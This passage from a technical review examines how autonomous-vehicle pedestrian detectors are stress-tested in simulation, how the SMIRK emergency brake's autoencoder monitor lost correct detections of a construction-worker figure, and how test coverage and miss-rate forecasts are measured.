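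Tuncali and colleagues compared this strategy with two others, running 20 trials of each with 200 simulations per trial. Annealing came closest to zero on average. Starting from the same 47 tests but varying the positions and speed at random did worse, and choosing everything at random did worst. In one of the 47 tests, the detector missed a white car ahead, but the test car steered around it. Annealing then found positions and a walking speed for which the same detection failure caused a rear-end collision.

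Unlike the Apollo study, these tests included a real detector, SqueezeDet, which the researchers trained on photographs and then on images from their simulator. But the car had only a camera and a simple program for avoiding collisions, and the researchers acknowledge that making it fail was relatively easy. The annealing stage also keeps the colours and car models from the first 47 tests. If a failure occurs only when black trousers, fog and a particular parked car appear together, the search can miss it when none of the starting tests contains all three.

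Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2019), in *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, added radar, lidar and requirements for the detector. For example, the system must correctly classify a road user within one second of their becoming visible to the lidar. Having requirements for both the detector and the car makes it possible to search specifically for detection failures that lead to a crash.

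### Rewarding likely failures

None of these scores depends on how likely a failure is. Adaptive stress testing, first developed for aircraft collision-avoidance systems, takes that likelihood into account. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied it to a simulated car with noisy sensors approaching a pedestrian crossing. *How Do We Fail?* (Delecki, Itkina and colleagues, 2022) extended it to perception, where the failure is a wrong estimate of what is on the road rather than a crash.

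Their program adds a disturbance to the sensor data at each time step and receives a reward:

- 0 if the perception system has failed
- the logarithm of the disturbance's probability if it has not yet failed
- a large penalty if the recording ends without a failure

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the most probable sequence that causes a failure gets the highest reward. Three disturbances with a probability of 0.1 each have a joint probability of 0.001. Two ordinary ones at 0.9 and an extreme one at 0.001 have a joint probability of 0.00081, so the first sequence gets a slightly higher reward. The program searches with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of disturbances and runs more simulations on the branches that have earned higher rewards.

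In a first demonstration, the disturbance deleted laser points from a single car, each with a probability of 10%, so each additional deletion makes the disturbance nine times less likely (0.1 / 0.9). The program found that deleting 15 points at one moment made the system predict that the car would travel in the opposite direction. An adversarial attack used for comparison deleted 112 points over the sequence and hid the car completely.

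In their main experiment, Delecki and colleagues simulated rain on 123 clear-weather recordings from nuScenes. They counted a tracking failure if the system lost a vehicle or misplaced it by more than 2 metres, and a prediction failure if all five of the most confident predictions ended more than 15 metres from the vehicle's true position. The table shows the share of recordings in which each method found a failure.

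| Rain rate and type of failure | Random search | Adaptive stress testing |
|---|---|---|
| 20–40 mm/h, tracking or prediction | 25.1% | 51.2% |
| 5–15 mm/h, tracking or prediction | 22.1% | 31.7% |
| 5–15 mm/h, prediction only | 21.9% | 29.3% |

Both methods ran for the same number of iterations, but the stress test took 90 minutes per recording and random search took 60. At equal running time, the stress test's advantage would be smaller, especially in lighter rain. The adversarial attack found tracking failures in 69.1% of the recordings, more than either method, but it deleted many more of the points on individual vehicles, which rain is unlikely to do.

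These figures concern vehicles, and the recordings do not change in response to the system's mistakes. The mistakes could still matter, however. In one failure, simulated rain made a car that was driving straight ahead in the next lane appear to be turning into the test car's path. A real system might have braked hard for no reason.

### Pedestrians trained to cause collisions

Another approach is to train the simulated pedestrian to cause a collision, rather than have a program choose the settings or disturbances as in the searches above. Yuhang Yang's master's thesis, *Suicidal Pedestrian*, does this in CARLA with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that bring more reward. The pedestrian starts within a limited distance of the car and can then move freely. According to HIIT's *Generation of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles*,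 one of the two reward functions favours any collision and the other favours high-speed collisions.

Yang tested two driving systems trained to imitate demonstrations using sensor data, and concluded that the pedestrian was effective at exposing their decision errors. But because the pedestrian was trying to be hit, a collision does not necessarily mean the car made an error. Replaying the pedestrian's movements with a rule-based expert like Fail2Drive's driving the car could show which collisions were avoidable.

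Chen, Yurtsever and Redmill (2023), in *Using Collision Momentum in Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Adversarial Pedestrian Modeling*, also train a simulated pedestrian to cause collisions, and report that their algorithm produces more severe collisions. This can help uncover faults that a gentler test would miss. However, rewarding severity can steer the search towards collisions that no car could avoid.

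The earlier stopping-distance example, with a car at 50 km/h, shows why. If the pedestrian steps out 27 metres ahead, the car hits them at about 11 km/h, and a slightly quicker response would prevent the collision. If the pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead, the car hits them at the full 50 km/h before its brakes act, even with a perfect detector. A program rewarded for impact speed will therefore learn to make the pedestrian step out too late for detection to matter. Sim-ATAV's search instead favours collisions in which the car barely hits the object, where a fraction of a second makes the difference.

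### Implausible failures and unknown frequencies

The main objection to all of these methods is that they find failures that would never happen and don't show how often the others would. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found that even a search for likely failures tends to produce failures the vehicle can't avoid, and to repeat the same types. When they built knowledge about driving into the search, it found a wider range of failures.

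A simpler response is to limit the range of each parameter. In the Apollo study, the user sets these ranges and can exclude, for example, a pedestrian who runs at 60 km/h. But values that are plausible separately can be impossible together. Rain, cloudiness and wetness are separate parameters in that study, so unless the user links them, the search can produce heavy rain with a clear sky and a dry road. Tight limits can also exclude the unusual but real behaviour that the test was meant to include.

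Other researchers make simulated pedestrians behave more realistically. Priisalu, Pirinen and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Scenarios with Diverse Pedestrian Behaviors for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, propose replacing hand-written rules of thumb with more advanced models of pedestrian behaviour. *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model* (2026) combines a human-like pedestrian with a search for dangerous scenes. Pu and colleagues train simulated drivers and pedestrians on real close encounters, then penalise collisions during further training instead of rewarding them.

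*HABIT* (2026) suggests that testers can find failures without simulating pedestrians who deliberately walk into traffic. It adapted about 30,000 human motions for CARLA and kept 4,730 that suited traffic scenes. InterFuser's collision rate was zero on CARLA's standard leaderboard but 5.24 per kilometre in these scenes, or about one collision every 190 metres. However, a scene with realistic body movements can still be unrealistic if the pedestrian starts walking at an unrealistic moment. The collision rate is so high that it needs to be compared with a careful driver's rate in the same scenes.

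Likelihood terms address the problem more directly, but they depend on an accurate probability model. In Delecki and colleagues' first demonstration, each laser point disappears independently of the others, whereas a passing van on a real road hides a whole block of points at once. The model would assign this common event an extremely low probability, so the likelihood term would steer the search away from it.

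The single most likely sequence may also belong to a rare kind of failure. Suppose one failure can happen in only one way, with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Another can happen in 10,000 ways, each with a probability of 1 in a million, so its total probability is 1 in 100. Adaptive stress testing would report the first, although the second is 100 times more common.

The failure rate of a search cannot replace these probabilities, because the search deliberately returns to dangerous settings. If 20 of 200 runs end in a collision, that does not mean the car has a 10% chance of hitting someone on the road. Suppose the detector misses 40% of pedestrians in heavy smoke, and one encounter in 100,000 happens in such smoke. The detector then misses 0.4 pedestrians in smoke per 100,000 encounters, or four per million. A tester can estimate the 40% in the simulator by sampling smoky scenes at random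 instead of steering towards failures, but needs real-world data to estimate how often encounters happen in heavy smoke.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving Under Pedestrian Behavioral Uncertainty* (2026) illustrates the same problem with behaviour. In its simulation, jaywalking made up 13% of crossings but 62% of collisions, so jaywalking was about 11 times as likely to end in a collision as other crossings. But the 13% depends on the personality traits the researchers gave their pedestrians. In a city where only 2% of crossings are jaywalking, jaywalking would account for about 18% of collisions at the same relative risk.

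*Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) combines statistical validation with a learned search for failures at a crossing in the CARLA simulator. The search could run for up to 10,000 episodes. It left out the pedestrian's intentions and errors in the car's sensor measurements, both of which would be needed to estimate how often a detector's misses lead to collisions.

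## Testing the monitor that rejects unfamiliar images

A search finds some of the conditions in which a detector fails, but a car will still meet others on the road. A run-time monitor has to recognise these by checking whether an input is too unfamiliar for the detector to be reliable.

A monitor can make two errors. It may accept a false detection, such as a box around a traffic cone, making the car brake unnecessarily. It may also reject a correct detection, so that the car fails to brake for a real person. A test that contains only strange objects cannot reveal the second error, because a monitor that rejected everything would get a perfect score. The published results for SMIRK, the simulated emergency brake from the first section, include enough data to count both errors.

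### From the radar to the brake

SMIRK uses a radar to find objects and a camera to decide whether they are people:

1. The radar detects an object, and the software calculates the time to a collision.
2. If that time is less than four seconds, the detector looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image.
3. If it finds one, the monitor judges whether the detected figure resembles the training data.
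4. A set of simple rules checks that the result makes physical sense, for example that the pedestrian is not flying.
5. If the combined confidence is high enough, the car brakes with full force.

The monitor runs only after the detector has found a pedestrian, and it can only delete detections. This can reduce false positives, but deleting a correct detection adds a miss. If the detector misses someone in a wheelchair, the monitor does not run, so it cannot correct the error.

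Borg and colleagues built the monitor to prevent "ghost braking", emergency braking with no pedestrian in the way. They judged that a driver would have no chance to counteract it, whereas a driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system has missed.

### How the autoencoder decides

The monitor is an autoencoder, like the one that Baresi and colleagues used to rank edited images. It compresses its input to 1,024 numbers, about 3% of the original data, and then rebuilds the picture. The reconstruction error is the average, over all pixels, of

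(original value − rebuilt value)²

If the error exceeds 0.004, the monitor rejects the detection.

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the autoencoder's reconstruction of an image of a familiar pedestrian is off by 0.05 at every pixel. The mean squared error is 0.05² = 0.0025, and the monitor accepts the image. If the pedestrian wears an orange vest that fills a fifth of the image, and the autoencoder has never processed such a vest, the reconstruction might be off by 0.15 there. The error then rises to 0.8 × 0.0025 + 0.2 × 0.0225 = 0.0065, and the monitor rejects the image, even if the detector has drawn a perfect box around the pedestrian.

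The developers set the threshold so that the monitor rejected about as many images as there were outliers (cylinders) in their validation images. Matching the two numbers does not guarantee that the monitor rejects the right images. For example, if there were 100 cylinders, it could reject 90 of them and ten people, and the numbers would still match.

The autoencoder first received the whole camera image. This worked for nightfall or heavy fog but not for a single unfamiliar object, a limitation shared with Baresi and colleagues' check. The developers then tried three ways of using only the area around the detection. Stretching the contents of the bounding box to the average proportions of a pedestrian worked best.

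The monitor is switched off for objects less than 10 metres away, where it could not reliably tell cylinders from people, probably because the training data contained few close-up images. Once the monitor has rejected an object, it keeps rejecting it in all later images. This stops a rejected cone from triggering the brakes later, but it also means that rejecting a pedestrian in one image can prevent braking for the rest of the approach.

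### Who appeared in which data set

Borg and colleagues divided the simulator's eight human figures and five geometric shapes among three data sets, so that no figure or shape appeared in more than one:

| Data set | People | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development (training and validation) | Man in casual clothes, woman in business-casual clothes, man in business clothes | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business-casual clothes | Sphere, cone |
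| Independent verification | Woman in business clothes, child, male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

Every pedestrian went through the same 616 scripted scenarios, which varied in speed, angle and distance. Each shape went through only 20, and always crossed the road at a right angle at 4 m/s. As a result, 97% of the verification images show a pedestrian.

On the internal test data, the monitor seemed to cost almost nothing. Within 80 metres, it reduced false positives from 444 to 13 and lost only 20 correct detections out of more than 101,000. Engineers who had not worked on the model then ran the independent verification, with these results within 80 metres:

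| | Detector alone | Detector with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Correct detections | 151,976 | 149,214 |
| False positives | 330 | 23 |
| Misses | 210 | 2,972 |

The monitor reduced the detector's false positives from 0.21% per image to 0.015%, below the permitted 0.1%. Judging by the tables for each group of people, nearly all the false positives it removed were shapes. But it also removed 2,762 correct detections, nine for every false positive. That ratio depends on the mix of images, and would be lower on a road with more cones and fewer people.

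All the lost detections were within 50 metres, where they matter most. The miss rate there rose from 0.18% to 3.2%, still below the permitted 7%. One results table gives 2,972 misses within 50 metres, the same number as within 80 metres. Another gives 2,927, which must be correct because the detector alone missed 165 and the monitor added 2,762. Either number gives a miss rate of 3.2%.

SMIRK's requirement on consecutive misses is that in 99% of all sequences of five images, the system may miss a pedestrian at most once. With the monitor, 2.3% of the sequences contained two or more misses, compared with 0.13% without it. Borg and colleagues count the 2.3% as a pass because their results tables apply a limit of 3%, but it exceeds the 1% limit implied by the requirement as written.

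### The construction worker

The average of 3.2% hides a large difference between the figures. The following losses are a calculation from the published tables, which list correct detections for each group with and without the monitor:

| Group | Only figure in the verification data | Detector alone | With monitor | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Construction worker | 67,555 | 65,009 | 2,546 |
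| Women | Woman in business clothes | 67,495 | 67,482 | 13 |
| Children | Child | 63,408 | 63,205 | 203 |

The construction worker accounts for 92% of the lost detections. A separate table for children lists 155 more correct detections with the monitor than this table does, but only the losses above add up to the total of 2,762 lost detections.

The verification data contain about 87,000 images of pedestrians within 50 metres. Because the scripts were identical for all three pedestrians, probably a third of these images, or 29,000, show the construction worker. By this estimate, the monitor rejected him in about 9% of his images. The published rates divide by all images, including those with nobody in view, which would make his miss rate about 8%. Both rates exceed the 7% limit, which the system met only because the other two pedestrians brought the average down.

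Borg and colleagues single out children as the most troublesome group and show that the miss rate for children within 50 metres is only 0.81%. Focusing on children makes sense for the detector alone, which had trouble with children far away, but it overlooks men, for whom the monitor did not work well even though the detector did.

The construction worker's clothing seems the most likely cause of his result. His absence from the training data cannot explain it alone, because all five figures in the two test sets were new to the autoencoder and it hardly ever rejected three of them. Partial views are not the main cause either, because only 61 of the lost detections involved someone at the edge of the image. The monitor did reject running people about twice as often as walking people, but all the figures ran in some scenarios. Repeating the same scenarios with the same figure in a business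 suit could show whether his clothing is the cause.

The results also depend heavily on which pedestrians the simulator's small catalogue includes and how they are split between the two tests. The developers would have found the problem before the verification if they had happened to put the construction worker in the internal test data. Had the simulator not included him, the monitor would have seemed nearly harmless in both tests.

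### Why the driving tests missed the problem

Borg and colleagues also ran the complete system in closed-loop tests, 25 with pedestrians and 13 with shapes. SMIRK braked for every pedestrian and for none of the shapes. It did the same when the testers repeated the scenarios with random changes of up to 10% in the numerical settings.

Two of the 25 runs ended in a collision. In one, a pedestrian started 15 metres from the car, and braking cut the speed from 11 m/s to 3.1 m/s before the impact. In the other, a pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, which was still moving at 15.99 m/s when it hit them. Any system would have little room to brake at such short distances, but immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have slowed the second car to about 6 m/s. Something other than the distance must therefore have delayed the braking. The recorded delay was zero, but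 the clock started only when the radar first reported the danger, so the recorded delay would not include a late radar report.

The tests did not reveal the monitor's problem with the construction worker for two reasons. First, he appeared in only four of the 25 pedestrian scenarios, because he was one of six figures across the small set of combinations the testers had chosen. Second, SMIRK started braking at the first image after the radar's warning in all 25 scenarios, so each run tested the monitor's decision on little more than one image, while the verification data contained tens of thousands.

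If the monitor had a 9% chance of rejecting him in each of those four first images, it would still have a 69% chance (0.91⁴) of accepting all four. With the four randomly changed versions added, it would have a 47% chance of accepting all eight. These numbers are only a rough guide, because real rejections probably cluster at particular distances and poses, but a perfect record in four runs is weak evidence.

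Testers could have used the image results to guide the driving tests, starting closed-loop runs from the distances and poses at which the monitor rejected the construction worker. Because an object stays rejected once the monitor rejects it, the car might not have braked at all in some of these runs.

### What spheres and cones can test

A monitor that accepts a sphere as a pedestrian is clearly broken, so the shapes are a useful minimum test. They are a much weaker test of whether the monitor would reject objects that resemble people, such as a scarecrow, a statue or a life-size picture on a bus stop. SMIRK's shapes were also easy to tell from people by radar, since they all shared one simple signature that differed from the one for people.

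Borg and colleagues draw a similar lesson about negative examples, the images from which a detector learns what is not a pedestrian. In their simulator, objects appear only if a script places them, and the only natural variation was moving clouds. They found that the detector could not distinguish people from shapes without images of cylinders in its training data. A camera on a real country road would record tree trunks, signposts and letterboxes without anyone having to think of them. They leave open how to specify which negative examples a simulated data set needs.

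The tests of a later monitor for CARLA have a similar weakness. *Enhancing Safety in AI-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles through Out-of-Distribution Monitoring* (Chen and Wang, 2025) replaces the autoencoder with a monitor that measures how far an image's features, the numbers the detector computes from it, lie from those of the training images. Detection generally got worse as this distance grew, and the monitor picked out unrelated pictures of animals. But such pictures differ from a street scene in almost every respect, so they are as easy to reject as a sphere.

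### Inputs that differ only slightly

Researchers call unfamiliar inputs "near" if they resemble the training data and "far" if they do not. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) notes that near inputs tend to be harder for existing methods to recognise as unfamiliar. It adds an "adjacent" category for inputs that overlap with the training data as much as possible, such as the same face with a different expression, and argues that existing benchmarks do not adequately assure safety in such cases. A construction worker is close to this category because he has the same body and gait as the men in the training data and differs mainly in his clothing.

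*Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) questions the assumption that autoencoders rebuild unfamiliar inputs badly. According to *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026), Bouman and Heskes showed in 2025 that an autoencoder can accurately rebuild an anomaly that lies between groups of normal examples, or even somewhat beyond them. A scarecrow in a suit might fall between SMIRK's man in casual clothes and its man in business clothes. The monitor could then accept the scarecrow and reject the construction worker, when the car needs it to do the reverse.

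Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *FindMeIfYouCan*, studied how detectors handle kinds of object absent from their training data. Detectors located objects similar to a known kind more easily, but more often mistook them for that kind. For example, a detector trained on horses might label a zebra as a horse. Detectors were more likely to miss dissimilar objects altogether, and a monitor that checks only finished detections cannot flag an object the detector missed. In one test set of an older benchmark, a detector trained on driving images drew no boxes in 59% of the images, and the benchmark's scores excluded those images.

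The same benchmark also counted every detection in its unfamiliar images as wrong, on the assumption that these images contained no familiar objects. Montoya and colleagues found people in some of the images. If a monitor had rejected a correct detection of one of these people, its score would have improved even though it had made the more dangerous of its two possible errors. Montoya and colleagues removed such images from their new version of the benchmark.

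### Predicting misses instead of unfamiliarity

The construction worker case shows that an unfamiliar person is not always a problem for the detector. All 2,762 detections lost to the monitor were correct, so it had no reason to intervene. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) states that a good monitor should make the system safer without making it less available, and should ideally intervene only when necessary.

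A monitor can instead be trained on the detector's mistakes. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) labelled an image unsafe if the detector had missed at least one person in it. Their monitor compares the detector's internal features with a representation of the same image from DINO, a general vision model. It learns to make the two similar for safe images and different for unsafe ones. Unlike SMIRK's monitor, it can raise an alarm about an image in which the detector has found nobody.

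On a large collection of everyday photographs, the detector found 64.3% of all people. With the monitor's threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the images that the monitor accepted. The rate rose because the monitor rejected images in which the detector missed a larger share of people, not because the detector improved. Suppose 100 people appear in a set of images and the detector finds 64. If the monitor rejects images containing 40 people, of whom the detector found 13, then the detector found 51 of the remaining 60, or 85%. On the road, the 40 people in the rejected images would still be in front of the car, and their safety would depend on how the car responds to the monitor's alarm.

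The advantage shrinks when the images themselves are unfamiliar. In pictures with rain, snow or fog, the detector found 71.4% of the people in accepted images, compared with 68.3% for a simpler monitor that measures the distance to the nearest training examples. Across six unfamiliar styles, including cartoons, sketches and tattoos, the averages were 34.2% and 32.8%. Zimmermann and colleagues describe the margins over older methods as large, which is true of the ordinary photographs but not of this average. The gain of three percentage points in bad weather is more relevant to driving than the results for styles such as cartoons.

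### When the monitor rejects an image

When SMIRK's monitor rejects a detection, the car does not brake and the human driver stays in control. This is defensible in a system that only assists an attentive driver. It would be dangerous in a driverless car, and even a human driver may not be watching the road, as happened in the Tempe crash.

The response also does not account for the object the radar has detected, which is still less than four seconds from a collision when the monitor rejects the image. The car should probably avoid hitting it even if it is a cube and not a person. SMIRK's developers assumed the car would have other systems to handle such objects, such as one that detects large animals.

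Hodge and colleagues write that developers should decide, as part of deploying the system, how to respond immediately to a monitor's alerts and how to correct the problem afterward. Zimmermann and colleagues mention that the immediate response could be to bring the car to a state of minimal risk or to ask a human operator. An operator is unlikely to help in time when a pedestrian is four seconds away.

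Gentle braking is a compromise between an emergency stop and no response. Suppose a car at 50 km/h rejects a detection of a stationary object 56 metres ahead, four seconds away. If it does nothing for 3.5 seconds and then brakes at 7 m/s², it hits the object at about 35 km/h. If it instead slows at 2 m/s² during those 3.5 seconds, it is down to 25 km/h with 19 metres left, and can easily stop. If the object turns out to be a harmless shadow, the car has lost a little time and the driver behind has not had to react to an emergency stop.

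*Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager, 2024) tests a more elaborate response to unfamiliar movement. Ten small neural networks predict where a pedestrian will go next. When their predictions differ strongly, the system treats the pedestrian's behaviour as unfamiliar, and the car stops relying on the predictions and avoids every place the pedestrian could reach at an assumed top speed.

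In simulations where a pedestrian behaved normally for 1.3 seconds and then ran straight at the car, the car avoided a collision in all 20 runs. It got past ordinary pedestrians in 60% of runs, compared with 70% when it always trusted the predictions. A car that was always cautious also avoided collisions but consistently failed to reach its destination. The monitor recognised 91.3% of the unfamiliar behaviour and raised false alarms in 4.4% of normal cases.

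With a larger prediction model and real traffic data, the monitor flagged 13.9% of normal pedestrian paths at least once. On a busy street, a car with this monitor would often slow down unnecessarily. The method also needs a pedestrian's location to predict their path, so it cannot protect someone whom the detector has missed or whose detection a monitor like SMIRK's has deleted.

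## Judging how much the tests cover

The tests exposed SMIRK's problem with the construction worker only because the simulator's catalogue happened to include him. Testers need a way to judge what their tests have left out. The usual measure is coverage, the share of conditions on a stated list that the tests have exercised. A high figure means little unless the reader knows what is on the list. If the only entry is "pedestrian", for example, a single test with one man crossing one road gives 100% coverage.

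### Turning the design domain into a list

ISO 34503, a 2023 standard, gives makers a common way to describe an operational design domain (ODD). It groups conditions under scenery (such as road types, junctions and roadworks), environmental conditions (such as weather and light) and dynamic elements (other road users and the car itself). A tester can go through such a description and mark each item that appears in at least one scenario.

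This makes it harder to forget roadworks altogether, but someone still has to decide how finely to divide each item. Pedestrians could be one entry or several, with separate entries for wheelchairs, costumes and reflective strips. Each entry that no test includes lowers the coverage figure, so a maker with a short list can look more thorough than one with a long list.

Quantities such as distance have no natural entries, so testers divide them into ranges, called equivalence classes, and assume the system behaves much the same throughout each range. SMIRK's plan has three classes for the pedestrian's starting distance: under 25 metres, 25 to 50 metres, and over 50 metres. In the earlier stopping-distance example, a car at 50 km/h needed about 28 metres to stop. It cannot stop in time for someone 26 metres ahead and can easily stop for someone 45 metres ahead, but a test at either distance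 counts as covering the whole middle class. Testers could avoid this by dividing the pedestrian's distance by the car's stopping distance and placing a class boundary at 1.

### Pairs and larger combinations

If a test has *k* parameters and each can take *v* values, there are

- full combinations: *v*^*k*
- *t*-way combinations: C(*k*, *t*) × *v*^*t*

Here C(*k*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* parameters out of *k*. With ten parameters of four values each, the numbers are:

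| Combinations to cover | Number | Fewest tests that could contain them all |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair of values | 45 × 16 = 720 | 16 |
| Every triple of values | 120 × 64 = 7,680 | 64 |
| Every full combination | 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |

Pair-wise coverage needs so few tests because each test contains 45 pairs. The plan needs at least 16 tests because any two parameters have 4 × 4 pairs of values, and a test can contain only one of them. In practice it usually needs a few more, since some tests repeat pairs that others already cover. Such sets of tests are called covering arrays. Tuncali and colleagues used them for settings with discrete values, such as car models.

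The argument for stopping at pairs or triples comes from experience with ordinary software. Simos (2017) gives examples of failures with one, two and three triggers: a device that crashes if someone enters an age over 100, a database update that fails only if the age is over 100 and the postcode is 5001, and a program that enters an endless loop only when three settings have particular values. SBA Research (2019), an Austrian research centre, states the general rule that if every fault needs at most *t* variables to trigger it, testing all *t*-way combinations is almost as good as testing everything. It adds that poorly chosen classes and timing problems can still hide faults.

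This rule may not hold for a pedestrian detector. SBA Research's slides link the small number of triggers to the way programmers write code, citing 7,685 "if" and "while" expressions from aircraft software. Such expressions often check only a few variables. A trained detector has no comparable list of conditions. Many features of the image each raise or lower its confidence a little, so a failure can depend on several of them together.

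Suppose SMIRK's detector gives a person a confidence score of 0.80, and fog, dark trousers, a long distance and a cluttered background each lower it by 0.10. Any three of these conditions leave the score at 0.50, above the threshold of 0.448, but all four lower it to 0.40 and the detector misses the person. A test plan that covers every combination of three conditions would include all four together only by chance. However, a tester who recorded the scores, rather than only whether the detector found the person, would see them fall toward the threshold, from 0.80 to 0.60 with two conditions and 0.50 with three.

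### Recounting SMIRK's test plan

SMIRK's closed-loop tests with pedestrians have six parameters:

| Parameter | Classes | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Starting position | Left of the road, centre, right | 3 |
| Starting distance | Under 25 m, 25–50 m, over 50 m | 3 |
| Figure | Six of the catalogue's eight people | 6 |
| Pedestrian's speed | 0, 1 or 3 m/s | 3 |
| Direction | Straight towards the car, diagonally towards, across, diagonally away, straight away | 5 |
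| Car's speed | Under 10 m/s, 10–15 m/s, 15–20 m/s | 3 |

Multiplying the last column gives 2,430 combinations. Borg and colleagues used a program called AllPairs to reduce them to 25 scenarios, which they say provide pair-wise coverage of all the classes.

That cannot be right if every pair counts. Six figures and five directions make 30 pairs, and each scenario has only one figure and one direction, so 25 scenarios can contain at most 25 of them. The published list contains 21:

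| Direction | Figures tested, out of six |
|---|---|
| Straight towards the car | 1 |
| Diagonally towards | 6 |
| Across | 6 |
| Diagonally away | 6 |
| Straight away | 2 |

Across all six parameters, the list contains 178 of the 216 possible pairs, or 82%. One scenario gives its distance as "left", evidently a misprint, and correcting it could add at most one pair.

Some of the missing pairs make sense because the developers chose scenarios that would end in a collision unless SMIRK braked. Someone who stands still five metres to the side of the car's path, or walks parallel to the road at that distance, is in no danger. These geometric limits could explain six of the 38 missing pairs, and perhaps a few others. But they apply equally to all six figures, so any movement that is possible for one, such as walking straight towards the car from the centre of the road, is possible for the rest.

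Another possible explanation is that some figures were deliberately excluded. Neither the paper's account of the test design nor the introduction to the code repository of RISE, the Swedish research institute responsible for SMIRK, mentions this. The scripts could still contain an undocumented rule that treats the figures differently, but the simulator gives no obvious reason for one, since every figure went through the same 616 scripts when the developers recorded their images.

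The gap matters because the only scenario with someone moving straight towards the car is the one in which SMIRK hit a running pedestrian at almost its full speed. With a single test, nobody can tell whether the direction, the short distance or the figure contributed. The randomly varied repeats don't help, because they change each number by at most 10%, so an angle of 0° stays at 0° and a diagonal of 45° never drops below 40.5°.

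In his four scenarios, the construction worker never moves straight towards or away from the car, never starts in the centre of the road, never stands still, and never meets a car in the fastest class. Five of the 25 scenarios differ only in the figure used. Nine more runs would cover the missing combinations of figure and direction, and choosing their other settings carefully would also fill many of the remaining gaps.

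The 13 scenarios with geometric shapes, drawn from 324 combinations, include no shapes that stand still or start on the road, although the plan lists both. The scenarios therefore miss some single values and every pair of values that includes them.

Even a perfect pair-wise plan would leave most larger combinations untested. SMIRK's parameters produce 1,062 triples, and each scenario contains 20 of them, so 25 scenarios can cover at most 500, or 47%. The tests on recorded images also leave out combinations. Borg and colleagues report results for running people and for men, but not for running men, so a weakness specific to running men might not show up in either average.

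### Weighting conditions by how often they occur

A plain coverage figure gives a rare condition the same weight as a common one. To correct this, testers can weight each condition by how often it occurs. Suppose a list has ten kinds of pedestrian, the tests include nine, and the missing kind, wheelchair users, accounts for one encounter in 10,000. Plain coverage is then 90%, and weighted coverage is 99.99%.

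The second figure better describes an ordinary day, but it obscures the conditions that out-of-distribution tests are meant to cover. In the invented example from the second section, a condition with the same frequency caused a third of all expected misses. Weighting by expected harm would make the figure reflect that condition's importance, but it requires the detector's miss rate in each condition, which nobody has measured for the untested ones.

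The choice of weights also depends on what the tester wants to represent. Borg and colleagues compare SMIRK's images with Swedish statistics from a 2014 study of collisions between vehicles and pedestrians:

| Group | Population | Accidents | Deadly accidents | SMIRK's images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 0–19 | 23% | 27% | 12% | 12.5% |
| Men, 20 and over | 39% | 31% | 57% | 50% |
| Women, 20 and over | 38% | 42% | 31% | 37.5% |

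According to the paper, the data was designed to resemble deadly accidents, with more women added for fairness. On that basis, children's share of the data is about right, but compared with all accidents it is less than half what it should be.

Using each of the catalogue's eight figures equally often would also produce exactly the shares in the last column, since four are men, three are women and one is a child. The resemblance to the accident statistics may therefore be partly due to the catalogue's makeup. The single child figure also represents everyone from a toddler to a 19-year-old, so a correct share of images is little indication of the variety within that group.

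### Forecasting a detector's performance in a new place

Weights become more useful when testers combine them with measured miss rates. O'Brien, Medoff and colleagues (2021), in *Network Generalization Prediction for Safety Critical Tasks in Novel Operating Domains*, use them to forecast how well a detector will do in a place where nobody has labelled any images. They divide the existing test results into contexts, such as dark city streets, and calculate

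predicted miss rate = sum over all contexts of (share of pedestrians in that context in the new place × miss rate measured in that context)

Suppose a detector misses 10% of people on bright streets and 40% on dark ones. If 80% of the people in the test set are on bright streets, the overall miss rate is 16%. In a new place where only 30% of people are on bright streets, the forecast miss rate is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 40% = 31%. This forecast assumes that the miss rates for bright and dark streets stay the same in the new place.

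Using many features would create an enormous number of contexts for the test images to fill, so O'Brien and colleagues rank the features by how much information each gives about the detector's misses. They lower a feature's rank if it repeats information from those already chosen. To decide how many to keep, they split the test data in half at random 50 times and used one half to predict the miss rate in the other. Three features worked best, with an average error of 0.63 percentage points: the brightness of the image in ten steps, whether the person is in the road, and whether the scene is a highway, a residential area or a city street. These give 10 × 2 × 3 = 60 contexts.

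They tested the method on Faster R-CNN, a pretrained detector, using 10,000 test images from a large American driving collection. They then formed four "new" domains from another 70,000 images in the same collection, divided by day or night and by small or large groups of people. The detector found 47% to 87% of the people. The forecasts were off by 0.5 to 2.5 percentage points for people off the road and by 2 to 5 points for people on it.

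These are good results for such a simple calculation, but all the images came from one collection. On two other collections, taken with different cameras, the error was mostly around 10 points. The forecast was too optimistic for Cityscapes, a collection of German street images, and that is the dangerous kind of error.

The test set also includes few people in the road, where safety matters most. It contained 484 people in the road, compared with 11,169 outside it, or about 16 for each of the 30 contexts with someone in the road. Even if a detector found all 16 people in a context, its true miss rate there could still be as high as about 17%.

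The method cannot estimate the miss rate in a context without test images, so O'Brien and colleagues cautiously assume a rate of 100%. If 5% of the people in the new place are in snow and the tests included no snow, this assumption adds 5 percentage points to the forecast miss rate, though the true addition could be anything from 0 to 5. In the four domains from the American collection, all the forecasts for people in the road were too pessimistic, and the researchers attribute this to untested contexts.

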